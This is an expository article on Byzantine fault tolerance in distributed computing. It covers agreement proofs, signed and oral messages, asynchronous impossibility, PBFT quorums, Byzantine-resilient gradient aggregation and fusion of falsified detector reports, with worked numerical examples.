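# Byzantine-resilient distributed machine learning and joint detection with dishonest nodes

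## Detectors that must decide together, and the ways they can fail

Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of distributed computing that studies how connected machines can reach a sound joint result when some of them malfunction or lie. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must use messengers to agree on a single plan, although some of the generals are traitors. The generals represent computers that check one another's results. Researchers have since studied the same problem in sensor networks that must decide whether something is present, and in groups of machines that jointly train a machine-learning model.

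Each machine in such a group is a node. An honest node follows the protocol, the fixed rules for what to send and how to decide, but it can still be mistaken. A Byzantine node may behave in any way, whether through a fault or on purpose. There are n nodes in total, and at most f of them may be Byzantine.

Suppose seven detectors watch different parts of a company's computer network and vote on whether an attack is under way. Each sends its vote to the other six, counts all seven votes and acts on the majority. An attack is under way. Three honest detectors have noticed it, two honest detectors have missed it, and the intruder controls the other two.

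If the intruder's detectors tell everybody "no attack", every honest detector counts four votes to three against an attack, and all five wrongly stand down. The intruder could also send "attack" to the three honest detectors that noticed the attack and "no attack" to the two that missed it. Then three honest detectors count five to two for an attack and two count four to three against, so they act on different decisions. Even if all seven detectors are honest, they will vote "no attack" unanimously when the intruder uses a method that none of them can recognise. This is a correlated error, in which several honest nodes make the same mistake for a shared reason, and no way of counting the votes removes it.

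Honest nodes can therefore agree on something incorrect. Lamport and his co-authors wanted all loyal generals to follow the same plan, and they wanted to prevent a few traitors from bringing about a bad one. They left "bad" undefined because it is hard to formalise. Under a majority vote, they reasoned, a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan would count as bad. That is reasonable for a choice between plans but not for detectors, because the attack either is or is not under way, and in the example two liars tip a close vote to the wrong side. Later in the paper, they acknowledged that a faulty radar may supply meaningless readings and that their method guarantees only that all processors use the same reading.

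### Crashes, Byzantine faults and equivocation

The mildest fault is a crash, in which a node works correctly until it stops and then sends nothing more. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) ranks faults by how destructive they are. After crashes come omission faults, in which a node follows its rules but loses some of the messages it sends or receives. Byzantine faults are the most destructive, though they are slightly milder when nodes sign their messages and nobody can forge another node's signature. A crashed detector deprives the group of one vote, but a Byzantine detector can cast a false vote while appearing healthy to some of its neighbours.

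Byzantine behaviour can be accidental. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, mention stalled processes and skewed data samples as practical sources of it. A node is dishonest only if it lies deliberately. Most of the theory can ignore this difference, since a protocol that withstands any behaviour withstands both accident and malice. But the difference matters for signatures. Lamport and colleagues noted that a simple scrambling function makes a random malfunction very unlikely to produce a valid signature, but that preventing a malicious operator from forging one takes cryptography.

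*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) defines equivocation as sending different messages to different nodes in the same round when the protocol calls for one message to all. The intruder's second trick in the example fits this definition, but the first does not, because it tells every node the same lie. Equivocation can also happen by accident. A failing component may put a borderline voltage on a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Once a group has dealt with equivocation, its nodes share a common set of reports, but any of those reports may still be false.

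"Byzantine" does not mean the same kind of opponent in every paper. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine nodes can work together and know everything about the system, including what the honest nodes have sent. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) assumes that Byzantine sensors act separately, each relying on its own imperfect observation of whether the signal is present. In the same setting, a defence that holds against the stronger opponent also holds against the weaker one, but the damage a weak opponent can do is only a lower limit on what a strong one could do.

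*Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) describes f as typically a crude upper bound on the true number of Byzantine nodes. Designers choose f in advance, and their guarantees no longer hold if the attacker captures more than f nodes.

### What a protocol has to achieve

*What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) gives the usual requirements for a protocol in which every node starts with an input and makes one irrevocable decision. Agreement means that no two honest nodes decide on different values. Validity means that if all honest nodes start with the same value, they decide on that value. Termination means that every honest node eventually decides.

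Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to satisfy. Detectors that always answer "no attack" satisfy agreement and termination, but violate validity because they ignore their own readings. Detectors that each keep their own opinion satisfy validity and termination. Detectors that wait forever never violate agreement or validity. Satisfying all three is hard when up to f nodes may do anything, and a single exchange of votes, as in the example, is not enough. Even with more rounds of messages, protocols need more than two-thirds of the nodes to be honest if the nodes cannot sign their messages.

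Validity ties the decision to the honest nodes' inputs, so a valid decision can still be wrong. If all five honest detectors have missed the attack, a valid protocol must output "no attack". If they start out divided, three against two, this form of validity permits either output.

Validity has other forms. Weak validity applies only when every node is honest and all start with the same value. Researchers use it in impossibility proofs, because a task that is impossible under the weaker requirement is also impossible under the stronger one. In the broadcast problem, where one designated node sends a value to the rest, validity means that the other honest nodes decide on the sender's value whenever the sender is honest. Agreement also has a looser version, which requires only that the honest nodes decide on values within a stated distance of one another. Lamport and colleagues gave the example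 of generals who must attack within ten minutes of each other.

Whether nodes can meet these requirements depends a good deal on how long messages take. In a synchronous network every message arrives within a known time limit, so a node that has heard nothing by then can assume that the sender is faulty and use a default value. In an asynchronous network every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on the delay. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson stressed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that a node then cannot tell whether another has died or is just slow. Real networks fall between the two, and choosing a time limit for them is awkward. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, compares a limit of ten minutes, which can cause very long waits, with one of a tenth of a second, which real messages may miss, breaking guarantees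 that depend on it. Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise called partial synchrony. In one version the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment onward. Honest nodes must never disagree, however late the messages, but they need to reach a decision only once the limit holds. Message delays particularly matter for intrusion detectors because an attack that floods a network with traffic can also delay the detectors' messages to one another.

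### Three arrangements of nodes

In the simplest arrangement, a trusted fusion centre collects the detectors' reports and makes the final decision. This is used in military surveillance, traffic monitoring and spectrum sensing, in which radios search for unused frequencies. In the version that Kailkhura and colleagues analyse, each sensor calculates how probable its reading would be if the signal were present and how probable if it were absent. It sends a 1 if the ratio of the first probability to the second exceeds a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. Sending a single bit saves bandwidth and energy. The centre declares the signal present if at least K of the n bits are 1, where the designer chooses K. The sensors are cheap and even honest ones make mistakes, so the model gives each honest sensor a probability of detecting a real signal and a probability of raising a false alarm. A Byzantine sensor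 makes its decision in the same way, then reverses it with some probability before sending.

When a single centre makes the decision, the detectors don't need to agree with one another. A detector that reports only to the centre cannot equivocate, so the only remaining problem is correctness. However, everything then depends on the centre, which Kailkhura and colleagues assume the attacker has not compromised. They also assume that the sensors' errors are independent of one another once the presence or absence of the signal is fixed. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it excludes the correlated error that caused all seven detectors above to fail.

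Peers with no central coordinator must combine their results themselves. Toulouse, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Consensus-Based Network Intrusion Detection in Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, describe a system close to the opening example. Detectors on different nodes of a network each calculate a score from their local traffic, using labelled records of past attacks and normal traffic. Each detector can communicate only with its direct neighbours. In every round it replaces its score with a weighted average of its own score and theirs, and it stops when the score barely changes.

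Suppose three detectors in a line have scores of 9, 3 and 0. With the weights that Toulouse and colleagues use, the scores become 7, 4 and 1 after one round and 6, 4 and 2 after two, and they continue to approach the overall mean of 4. All three detectors can then make the same decision from the same number, although the two at the ends never exchange messages directly. The procedure does not check whether the numbers exchanged are honest. A dishonest detector can start from a false reading, repeat one fixed number whatever its neighbours send, or add a little to its score in each round. It may do this to hide an attack, but Toulouse and colleagues point out that an intruder with a longer plan may prefer to cause false alarms until the administrators stop trusting the system.

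In the remaining arrangement, machines called workers help a central server to train a model. A model contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training changes them step by step so that the model makes smaller errors on a body of examples. The guide for each step is the gradient, a vector with one entry for each parameter, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in error as that parameter changes. Computing it over a large body of data is expensive, so the server shares out the work. This is distributed gradient descent, and it repeats four steps:

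1. The server sends the current parameters to all workers.
2. Each worker draws a sample from its data and computes the gradient on that sample.
3. The workers send their gradients to the server.
4. The server combines the gradients into one vector, ordinarily by averaging them, and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the error.

In symbols, the update in round t is

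$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n),$$

where x is the list of parameters, V₁ to Vₙ are the vectors that the workers sent, F is the rule for combining them and γ is the step size. With a single parameter at 2.0, gradients of 3, 4 and 5 from three workers, and a step size of 0.1, the average gradient is 4 and the parameter moves to 1.6.

Honest workers in this scheme draw different samples, so their gradients vary around the true one, and the server cannot simply discard whichever vector differs from the rest. It also cannot safely average them, because one false vector can move the average to any value. If every machine repeated the same computation, the honest answers would match and a vote could settle the result, but Blanchard and colleagues observe that this would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. Their analysis assumes that the server is reliable. As with a fusion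 centre, this ensures agreement because there is only one official copy of the model, but the combined vector may still be far from the true gradient.

Federated learning is a form of distributed training in which devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server. Yang and colleagues give as reasons for it the privacy of smartphone data and the limited communication links of sensor networks. False updates are harder to recognise in federated learning because the server cannot see the data behind an update, and an unusual update may come from an honest device whose data differs greatly from that of other devices. The literature calls such differences between honest workers heterogeneity.

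Training can also work without a server. *Garfield* (2020), a paper on software for Byzantine-resilient training, describes a variant in which every machine keeps its own copy of the model, sends its gradients directly to the others and combines what it receives. The copies can drift apart, so agreement becomes a problem again. Many writers call this decentralised training and reserve "distributed" for systems with a server, but Yang and colleagues warn that others use the two words interchangeably or with their meanings swapped.

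### Proofs, experiments and operating records

Unlike testing, a proof covers every behaviour its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee is lost if an assumption fails, for example if messages arrive later than the proof allows or the intruder holds f + 1 nodes. Impossibility proofs also depend on their assumptions. After proving one for asynchronous networks, Fischer and colleagues wrote that it did not show that such problems have no solution in practice. They took it as a reason to work with more realistic timing assumptions and less strict requirements. The experience of Lamport and colleagues is a reason to insist on full proofs in this field. They reported having seen plausible arguments for false results, and they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics in which informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong.

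In a controlled experiment, the researchers decide which nodes are Byzantine and what those nodes do, and they know the right answer. Toulouse and colleagues, for example, simulated their detectors on a public dataset of network traffic with labelled attacks, so they could count missed attacks and false alarms exactly. Such experiments measure harm that proofs often bound only loosely, and they can reveal that a defence that works in theory is too slow to use. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, but no experiment can show that it would survive attacks nobody thought to try. The two defences in the Toulouse study, for instance, were built for a single attacker.

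Records of systems in use, such as incident reports and operating logs, capture faults that nobody staged. They are the best guide to which faults actually happen and to whether real networks stay within the time limits and values of f that the proofs assume. However, usually nobody knows how many nodes were Byzantine at the time, and there is no identical system without the defence for comparison. A successful lie may also have left no trace in the log, so a long record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

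## Proofs about agreement: how many dishonest nodes a network can bear

The first proofs about Byzantine nodes grew out of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control that the research institute SRI International was developing in the late 1970s. Its processors had to synchronise their clocks and agree on sensor readings. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) reports that the researchers at first naively assumed simple majority votes would be enough, and that the theorems came from gradually realising they were not. Lamport recalled in a later note that people had generally believed three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty processor.

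In the problem posed by Pease and his co-authors, each of n nodes holds a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading. After exchanging messages in pairs, each honest node writes down a list with one value for every node. All honest nodes must write the same list, and the entry for each honest node must be that node's private value. The shared entry for a Byzantine node can be anything, and the honest nodes don't need to identify which nodes are Byzantine. Once the lists match, the honest nodes can apply any fixed rule, such as a majority vote or a median, and get the same result.

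In 1982 Lamport and colleagues simplified the task by filling in one entry of the list at a time. One node, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All honest lieutenants must follow the same order (agreement), and if the commander is honest, they must follow the order it sent (validity). Each node takes a turn as commander until the list is complete. For the seven detectors in the opening example, an "order" is one detector's vote. Agreement on vectors, such as a model's parameters, raises further difficulties.

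### Why three nodes cannot cope with one liar

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, A and B, and one of the three is Byzantine. Their messages are "oral", meaning that the sender fully controls the content and can misreport what others have told it.

Suppose first that the commander is honest and orders both lieutenants to attack, but B is Byzantine and tells A that it was ordered to retreat. A has heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from B. Validity requires A to attack.

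Now suppose the commander is Byzantine and orders A to attack and B to retreat. Both lieutenants are honest, so B tells A that it was ordered to retreat. A has received the same messages as before, so it cannot tell the two situations apart and must attack again.

The same argument applies to B with the orders reversed. If an honest commander had ordered a retreat and a Byzantine A had reported "attack", validity would have required B to retreat. B receives the same messages when a Byzantine commander orders A to attack and B to retreat, so B retreats while A attacks, and agreement fails.

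More rounds of questions do not help, because in each round a Byzantine node can work out what an honest node would say in the other situation and say that. Pease and colleagues proved that no protocol for three nodes works, even with infinitely many rounds.

The same limit applies to larger networks. Suppose somebody had a protocol by which six nodes could tolerate two Byzantine ones. Three nodes could then run it among themselves, each playing the parts of two of the six. A single Byzantine node among the three would control only two of the six parts, which the protocol tolerates by assumption, so the three nodes would reach agreement. Since they cannot, the six-node protocol cannot exist either. In general, agreement with oral messages requires

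$$n > 3f,$$

which means at least 4 nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node, 7 to tolerate two and 10 to tolerate three. The opening example, with two Byzantine detectors out of seven, is just within the limit.

Approximate agreement does not reduce the number of nodes required. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time an honest commander names. If three generals could do this despite one traitor, they could also agree exactly. The commander would name 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time was 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time was 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone in between would copy the other lieutenant, or retreat if the other was undecided too. Two honest lieutenants' times would differ by at most ten minutes, so one could never choose to attack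 while the other chose to retreat. But three generals cannot agree exactly when one is a traitor, so they cannot agree approximately either.

### Four nodes, message by message

A fourth node makes the problem solvable. With f = 1, the oral-message protocol of Lamport and colleagues has three steps:

1. The commander sends its order to lieutenants A, B and C.
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order it received to the other two.
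3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the three orders it now holds, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants. A missing message counts as "retreat".

Suppose the commander is Byzantine and the three lieutenants, A, B and C, are honest. The commander sends "attack" to A and C and "retreat" to B. Each lieutenant then relays its order to the other two, so every lieutenant holds two orders to attack and one to retreat, and all three attack. The commander can influence which order the lieutenants follow, but it cannot make them disagree, because they all end up with the same three orders.

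Now suppose the commander is honest and sends "attack" to everybody, but C is Byzantine. A and B pass the order on truthfully, while C tells both of them "retreat". A and B each receive "attack" twice, from the commander and from each other, and "retreat" once, from C, so both follow the majority and attack.

| Byzantine node | Lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other lieutenants | Decision |
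|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | A | attack | retreat (B), attack (C) | attack |
| Commander | B | retreat | attack (A), attack (C) | attack |
| Commander | C | attack | attack (A), retreat (B) | attack |
| C | A | attack | attack (B), retreat (C) | attack |
| C | B | attack | attack (A), retreat (C) | attack |

With two Byzantine nodes among seven, relaying the order once is not enough, because the commander and one lieutenant may both be Byzantine, and that lieutenant can give different reports to different lieutenants. Each lieutenant therefore acts as commander in the protocol above to send the order it received to the other five, which adds a third round. If the original commander is Byzantine, only one of the six lieutenants is Byzantine, and the protocol for one Byzantine node can handle it. If the original commander is honest, four of the six lieutenants are honest too, and their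 truthful reports form a majority.

The number of messages grows exponentially. For each commander, four nodes exchange 9 messages, seven exchange 156, and ten, protecting against three Byzantine nodes, exchange 3,609. Dolev and Strong (1982) reduced this to polynomial growth in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, so the number of messages is not a fundamental obstacle like the requirement that n > 3f.

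### Signatures and the number of rounds

If nodes sign their messages and nobody can forge an honest node's signature, a Byzantine node can still lie about its own value, contradict itself or stay silent, but it cannot misreport what an honest node told it. The three-node argument therefore no longer holds. When an honest commander orders an attack, a Byzantine B cannot show A a signed order to retreat. When a Byzantine commander signs "attack" for A and "retreat" for B, the lieutenants show each other their orders. Both then see that the commander signed conflicting orders, so they know it is Byzantine and follow a default fixed in advance.

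Lamport and colleagues proved that, with signed messages, honest nodes can agree on one commander's order however many nodes are Byzantine. A vote among all the nodes needs an honest majority even with signatures. Suppose two of four nodes may be Byzantine. Nodes 1 and 2 behave like honest nodes that start with "attack", and nodes 3 and 4 like honest nodes that start with "no attack". If nodes 3 and 4 are Byzantine, validity requires nodes 1 and 2 to decide "attack", and if nodes 1 and 2 are Byzantine, it requires nodes 3 and 4 to decide "no attack". The messages are the same in both cases and when all four nodes are honest, so in that third case the two pairs reach opposite decisions. The minimum for a vote with signatures is therefore n = 2f + 1.

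Signatures do not make agreement fast. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) illustrates this with a protocol by Dolev and Strong. Suppose f = 1, and the nodes pass on the commander's signed order in the second round and then decide. A Byzantine commander can send nothing in the first round and send an order to only one node in the second. That node follows the order while the others use the default, because no round remains in which to pass the order on.

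The remedy is to require more signatures on later messages. In the second round, a node accepts an order only if both the commander and another node have signed it. At most one of these signers is Byzantine, so at least one is honest and has sent the order to everybody. For larger f, a message that arrives in round k needs k different signatures. An order that arrives in round f + 1 must therefore carry f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest node.

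A late message does not count under this rule, even if all its signatures are genuine, so the nodes need reasonably accurate clocks. Lamport and colleagues set the deadline for a message with k signatures at k(μ + τ) after the start, where μ is the longest possible message delay and τ is the largest difference between two honest clocks. If messages take up to two seconds and clocks differ by up to one second, a message with three signatures must arrive within nine seconds. A participating node knows whether a message met its deadline, but it cannot prove this to someone who reads the result later. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the protocol fails for such outside readers once half of the nodes may be Byzantine.

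Dolev and Strong proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever information the nodes exchange. Protocols that make random choices can beat this worst-case limit on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives a signed protocol for n = 2f + 1 that takes 10 rounds on average if the attacker chooses which nodes to corrupt in advance, and 16 if it can choose them during the run. These averages do not depend on n, whereas a protocol without random choices needs 51 rounds in the worst case when 50 of 101 nodes may be Byzantine.

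### When messages have no time limit

All of these protocols rely on knowing how long to wait for a message. In a 1982 report, published in a journal in 1985, Fischer and colleagues proved that without a known limit on that wait, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one node may crash. In a deterministic protocol, a node's input and the messages it receives determine everything it does. The theorem holds even if no node is Byzantine, no message is lost and only one node ever has to decide.

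The proof concerns undecided states of the network, from which either result is still possible. At least one starting state must be undecided. With three nodes, changing one input at a time gives the starting states 000, 100, 110 and 111. The first leads to 0 and the last to 1. If none of the four were undecided, two neighbouring states, which differ in only one node's input, would lead to different results. But if that node crashes before sending anything, the other nodes cannot distinguish the two states and must decide the same way in both. One of the two states can therefore lead to either result.

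From an undecided state, the network can always move to another undecided state. Suppose instead that delivering some waiting message would always settle the result, whatever happened first. Then at some point delivering it immediately would lead to one result, and delivering it one step later would lead to the other. If the intervening step happens at a different node, both orders of the two events produce the same state, which cannot lead to two different results. If it happens at the same node, that node may fall silent right afterwards. The others must then decide without it, in case it has crashed, but they cannot know which event came first, so any decision they make contradicts one of the two results.

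So some order of events always delivers the chosen message and leaves the network undecided. Repeating this forever, with each waiting message in turn, produces a run in which every message arrives but no node decides. No node crashes in this run, so the possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision.

The theorem shows that such an order of deliveries exists, but not that it is likely. The order could keep the protocol from finishing, but it would not make nodes decide on different values. Fischer and colleagues linked the theorem to a practical weakness in the asynchronous protocols that databases used to commit transactions, which all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability" in which one slow machine could hold up all the others.

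*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey, lists several ways round the theorem, including special components that detect failures. The two most relevant here are randomisation and assumptions about timing. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, took the first route with a protocol for crashes that repeats these steps:

1. Each node sends its current value to all nodes and waits for n − f values, since f nodes may never answer.
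2. If more than n/2 of these values are the same, the node proposes that value to everybody. Otherwise it reports that it has no proposal.
3. The node waits for n − f of these second messages. If more than f of them propose the same value, it decides on that value. If at least one does, it adopts the value for the next round. If none does, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

Nodes cannot propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs the support of more than half of all nodes. If one node decides after seeing more than f proposals, every other node sees at least one of them, because it misses at most f messages. All the others therefore adopt the same value and decide on it in the next round. If no node decides, the coin tosses will eventually match. An attacker who controls the order in which messages are delivered cannot prevent this, because they cannot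 foresee the tosses.

If fewer than half of the nodes crash, the rest decide with probability 1, although an endless run remains conceivable. Ben-Or noted that the expected number of rounds can be exponential, but stays constant if f grows no faster than the square root of n. His version for Byzantine faults needs n > 5f, and he did not know whether that was the best possible. A year later Gabriel Bracha published a protocol that reached the limit of n > 3f.

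Dwork and colleagues took the second route, partial synchrony, in which a time limit on messages holds only from some unknown moment onward. In their protocols, a node tries to bring others round to a value it has found acceptable, and decides once enough of them have confirmed the change. Tolerating late messages takes more nodes, except against Byzantine faults with oral messages:

| Type of fault | Minimum n if the time limit always holds | Minimum n if it holds only eventually |
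|---|---|---|
| Crashes | no minimum relative to f | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, signed messages | no minimum for one commander's order; 2f + 1 for a vote | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine, oral messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Signatures thus lose their advantage when messages may be late. The arithmetic of practical protocols explains why.

### Quorums in practical protocols

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) presented a protocol, usually called PBFT, designed for networks such as the internet. It keeps copies of a service, such as a file store, on n machines called replicas. The honest replicas must carry out the same requests in the same order, or their copies will differ.

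No single replica's word counts for much in PBFT. Every important step needs matching messages from a quorum, which is a set of 2f + 1 replicas out of 3f + 1. A quorum cannot be larger, because f replicas may never answer and only 2f + 1 would then remain. It also cannot be smaller, because any two quorums must have an honest replica in common. Two quorums together have 4f + 2 places to fill from only 3f + 1 replicas, so the number they share is at least

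$$(2f+1) + (2f+1) - (3f+1) = f + 1.$$

Any two quorums share at least f + 1 replicas. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. With f = 2 and n = 7, a quorum has five members and any two quorums share at least three. Two of the three may be Byzantine, but the third is honest and will not confirm two contradictory statements.

With only six replicas and f = 2, the group could wait for no more than four answers, and two sets of four may share only two replicas. If both are Byzantine, they can confirm one request to the first set and a conflicting request to the second. Signatures would eventually expose them because they would have signed both statements, but if messages between the two sets are late, the honest replicas will already have acted. If replicas could only crash, one shared replica would be enough because it would never confirm conflicting requests, so 2f + 1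 replicas suffice for crashes.

One replica, the primary, proposes the order of requests. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, gives a simplified account of how a request proceeds:

1. A client sends its request to the primary, which gives it the next number and announces this to the other replicas.
2. Each replica checks that it has not already accepted a different request with that number. If it has not, it tells all the others that it accepts the assignment.
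3. A replica that has the primary's announcement and 2f matching acceptances tells the others that it is ready to commit.
4. A replica that has collected 2f + 1 such commit messages carries out the request, once it has carried out all earlier ones, and replies to the client.
5. The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent the same one, since at least one of them must be honest.

Suppose that there are seven replicas, and that the primary and one accomplice are Byzantine. The primary tells three honest replicas that request X has number 25, and tells the other two honest replicas that request Y has that number. The two Byzantine replicas support both requests. X can get the five supporters needed for a quorum, but Y can get only four. For both to succeed, each would need three different honest supporters, and there are only five honest replicas.

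The commit messages in step 3 ensure that a committed request keeps its number if the primary changes. When the primary seems to have failed, the replicas replace it, and the new primary asks a quorum what has happened so far. This quorum overlaps with the one that committed the last request, so at least one honest replica can report that request's number. The replicas use timers to decide when to replace a primary, but a badly chosen timer cannot make them execute different requests. An attacker who floods the network can therefore stop the service while the flood lasts, but cannot corrupt it.

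Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), tested a file system built on PBFT with four and seven replicas. It ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than standard file systems without replication. With these measurements, they answered the objection that such protocols were too slow to use, at least for small groups. They did not measure how often real attackers would capture more than f replicas. Because every replica sends messages to all the others, the number of messages grows with the square of n.

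### Inputs, the value of f and identities

If the seven detectors of the opening example distribute their votes with the oral-message protocol, the intruder can no longer make the honest ones disagree, but can still change the result of the close vote by casting two "no attack" votes. Validity concerns only the honest nodes' inputs, and the theorems do not address whether an attack is really under way. They also do not protect against mistakes that honest nodes share. Lamport and colleagues recommended that a missile defence system use several radars as well as several processors, but this helps only if the radars do not all fail in the same way.

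Designers choose f in advance, and it also determines quorum sizes and the number of signed rounds. A node that breaks the rules only when it profits, as a blockchain validator might, counts towards f too.

Whether a chosen f is realistic depends heavily on whether nodes fail independently. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of capturing each of seven replicas. If the captures are independent, the intruder captures three or more about once in 30,000 attempts. If all seven run the same software and one flaw exposes them all, this happens once in 100 attempts. Castro and Liskov conceded that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. Their 1999 paper recommended that each replica have its own version of the software and operating system, its own password and its own administrator.

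They later added a way to make the bound easier to keep. Every replica recovers at regular intervals, whether or not anybody suspects it, so an intruder must capture more than f replicas within a short window, which can be a few minutes, to defeat the system. The total number captured over the system's life can then be much larger than f. This assumption is considerably weaker, but it still limits how fast the intruder can work.

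Finally, the theorems take the list of nodes as given and assume that a receiver knows which of them sent each message. Ben-Or remarked that Byzantine agreement is impossible without this knowledge. Fixed lines or signatures can stop one node from impersonating another, but they do not stop one attacker from joining under several names, often called a Sybil attack. With signatures, one machine can hold many keys. If an intruder who controls two of seven detectors registers one more, three of the eight are Byzantine, and tolerating three takes at least ten nodes. Something outside the protocol, such as an administrator who keeps a fixed list of members, must limit how many identities one party can obtain.

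## Proofs about correctness: joint detection from falsified reports

An agreement protocol can give the five honest detectors in the opening example the same list of votes. Whether they decide correctly from that list depends on three things that distributed detection theory quantifies: how accurate the detectors are, what the liars send and how the group counts the votes.

In the basic joint detection problem, each detector sends a trusted fusion centre a 1 for "signal present" or a 0 for "signal absent", and the centre declares the signal present if it receives at least K 1s. P_d is the probability that a detector detects a real signal, and P_f is the probability that it raises a false alarm. *The Internet of Things* (2018) gives the example of sensors that judge whether conditions in a factory are hazardous for the workers. Lowering K causes more false alarms but fewer missed hazards.

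Counting bits treats all detectors alike. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best rule for honest detectors of unequal quality. The centre keeps a running total, to which detector i adds

$$\ln\frac{P_{d,i}}{P_{f,i}} \ \text{ if it reports 1}, \qquad \ln\frac{1-P_{d,i}}{1-P_{f,i}} \ \text{ if it reports 0}.$$

The centre declares the signal present if the total exceeds ln(P₀/P₁), where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities, before any report arrives, that the signal is absent or present. If both are one half, the total only has to be positive. A detector that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the signal is present, has a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, and one that is right 80% of the time has a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4. The better detector outweighs three of the weaker ones but not four. If all detectors are equally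 good and make both kinds of error equally often, the rule becomes a simple majority vote.

### The vote of seven detectors

Suppose each of the seven detectors is right 90% of the time, whether or not an attack is under way, and their errors are independent. A majority of seven honest detectors is wrong only when at least four err at once, which happens 0.27% of the time. If two of the seven always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the five honest detectors err, which happens 8.1% of the time. If three always vote for the wrong answer, a single honest error is enough, and the majority is wrong 34% of the time.

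A detector can always vote wrongly only if it knows the right answer. A Byzantine detector that has nothing but its own reading to go by can reverse its own decision, which is the wrong vote 90% of the time. The difference is small when there are few liars:

| Byzantine detectors among seven | Majority wrong if they always vote wrongly | Majority wrong if they reverse their own decisions |
|---|---|---|
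| 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 34% | 26% |
| 4 | 100% | 74% |

Two Byzantine nodes out of seven are within the limit for agreement, n > 3f, so the honest detectors are guaranteed to reach the same decision. But that decision is wrong about thirty times as often as it would be if all seven were honest, and it is hardly better than that of a single honest detector, which errs 10% of the time. With signed messages and a known time limit, seven nodes can agree on a vote when three are Byzantine, but a single honest detector would then do much better than the group.

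### When the reports carry no information

Papers on detection usually give the number of Byzantine nodes as a fraction α of the total. The blinding fraction is the α at which the reports no longer say anything about the truth, so that the centre might as well ignore them. Kailkhura and colleagues derived it for Byzantine sensors that reverse their own decisions. The centre does not know which sensors these are, so from its point of view any report comes from a Byzantine sensor with probability α. It receives a 1 with probability

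$$\pi_1 = (1-\alpha)P_d + \alpha(1-P_d) \ \text{ if the signal is present},$$
$$\pi_0 = (1-\alpha)P_f + \alpha(1-P_f) \ \text{ if it is absent}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\pi_1 - \pi_0 = (1-2\alpha)(P_d - P_f).$$

The reports are informative only if this difference is not zero, and it reaches zero at α = 0.5, however good the sensors are. Sensors that reverse only some of their decisions must make up a larger fraction of the network to blind the centre. If they turn a 0 into a 1 with probability P₁₀ and a 1 into a 0 with probability P₀₁, the blinding fraction is 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁), which is at least one half.

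The damage begins well before that point. With P_d = 0.9, P_f = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the two report probabilities are

$$\pi_1 = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66, \qquad \pi_0 = 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34.$$

The gap between them has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.32. A centre that knows about the attack can adjust its threshold, and Kailkhura and colleagues give the best value of K as the smallest whole number that is at least

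$$\frac{\ln(P_0/P_1) + n\,\ln\frac{1-\pi_0}{1-\pi_1}}{\ln\frac{\pi_1(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi_1)}}.$$

If the signal is as likely to be present as absent, the formula requires four of seven votes with or without the attack. The attack does more harm when the signal is rare. Suppose the signal is present one time in a hundred. With seven honest detectors, the centre should require five votes, and it will detect 97% of real signals. At α = 0.3, the formula requires all seven votes. A real signal produces seven 1s with probability 0.66⁷, or about 5%, so the centre misses about 95% of real signals even though it has adapted perfectly to the attack.

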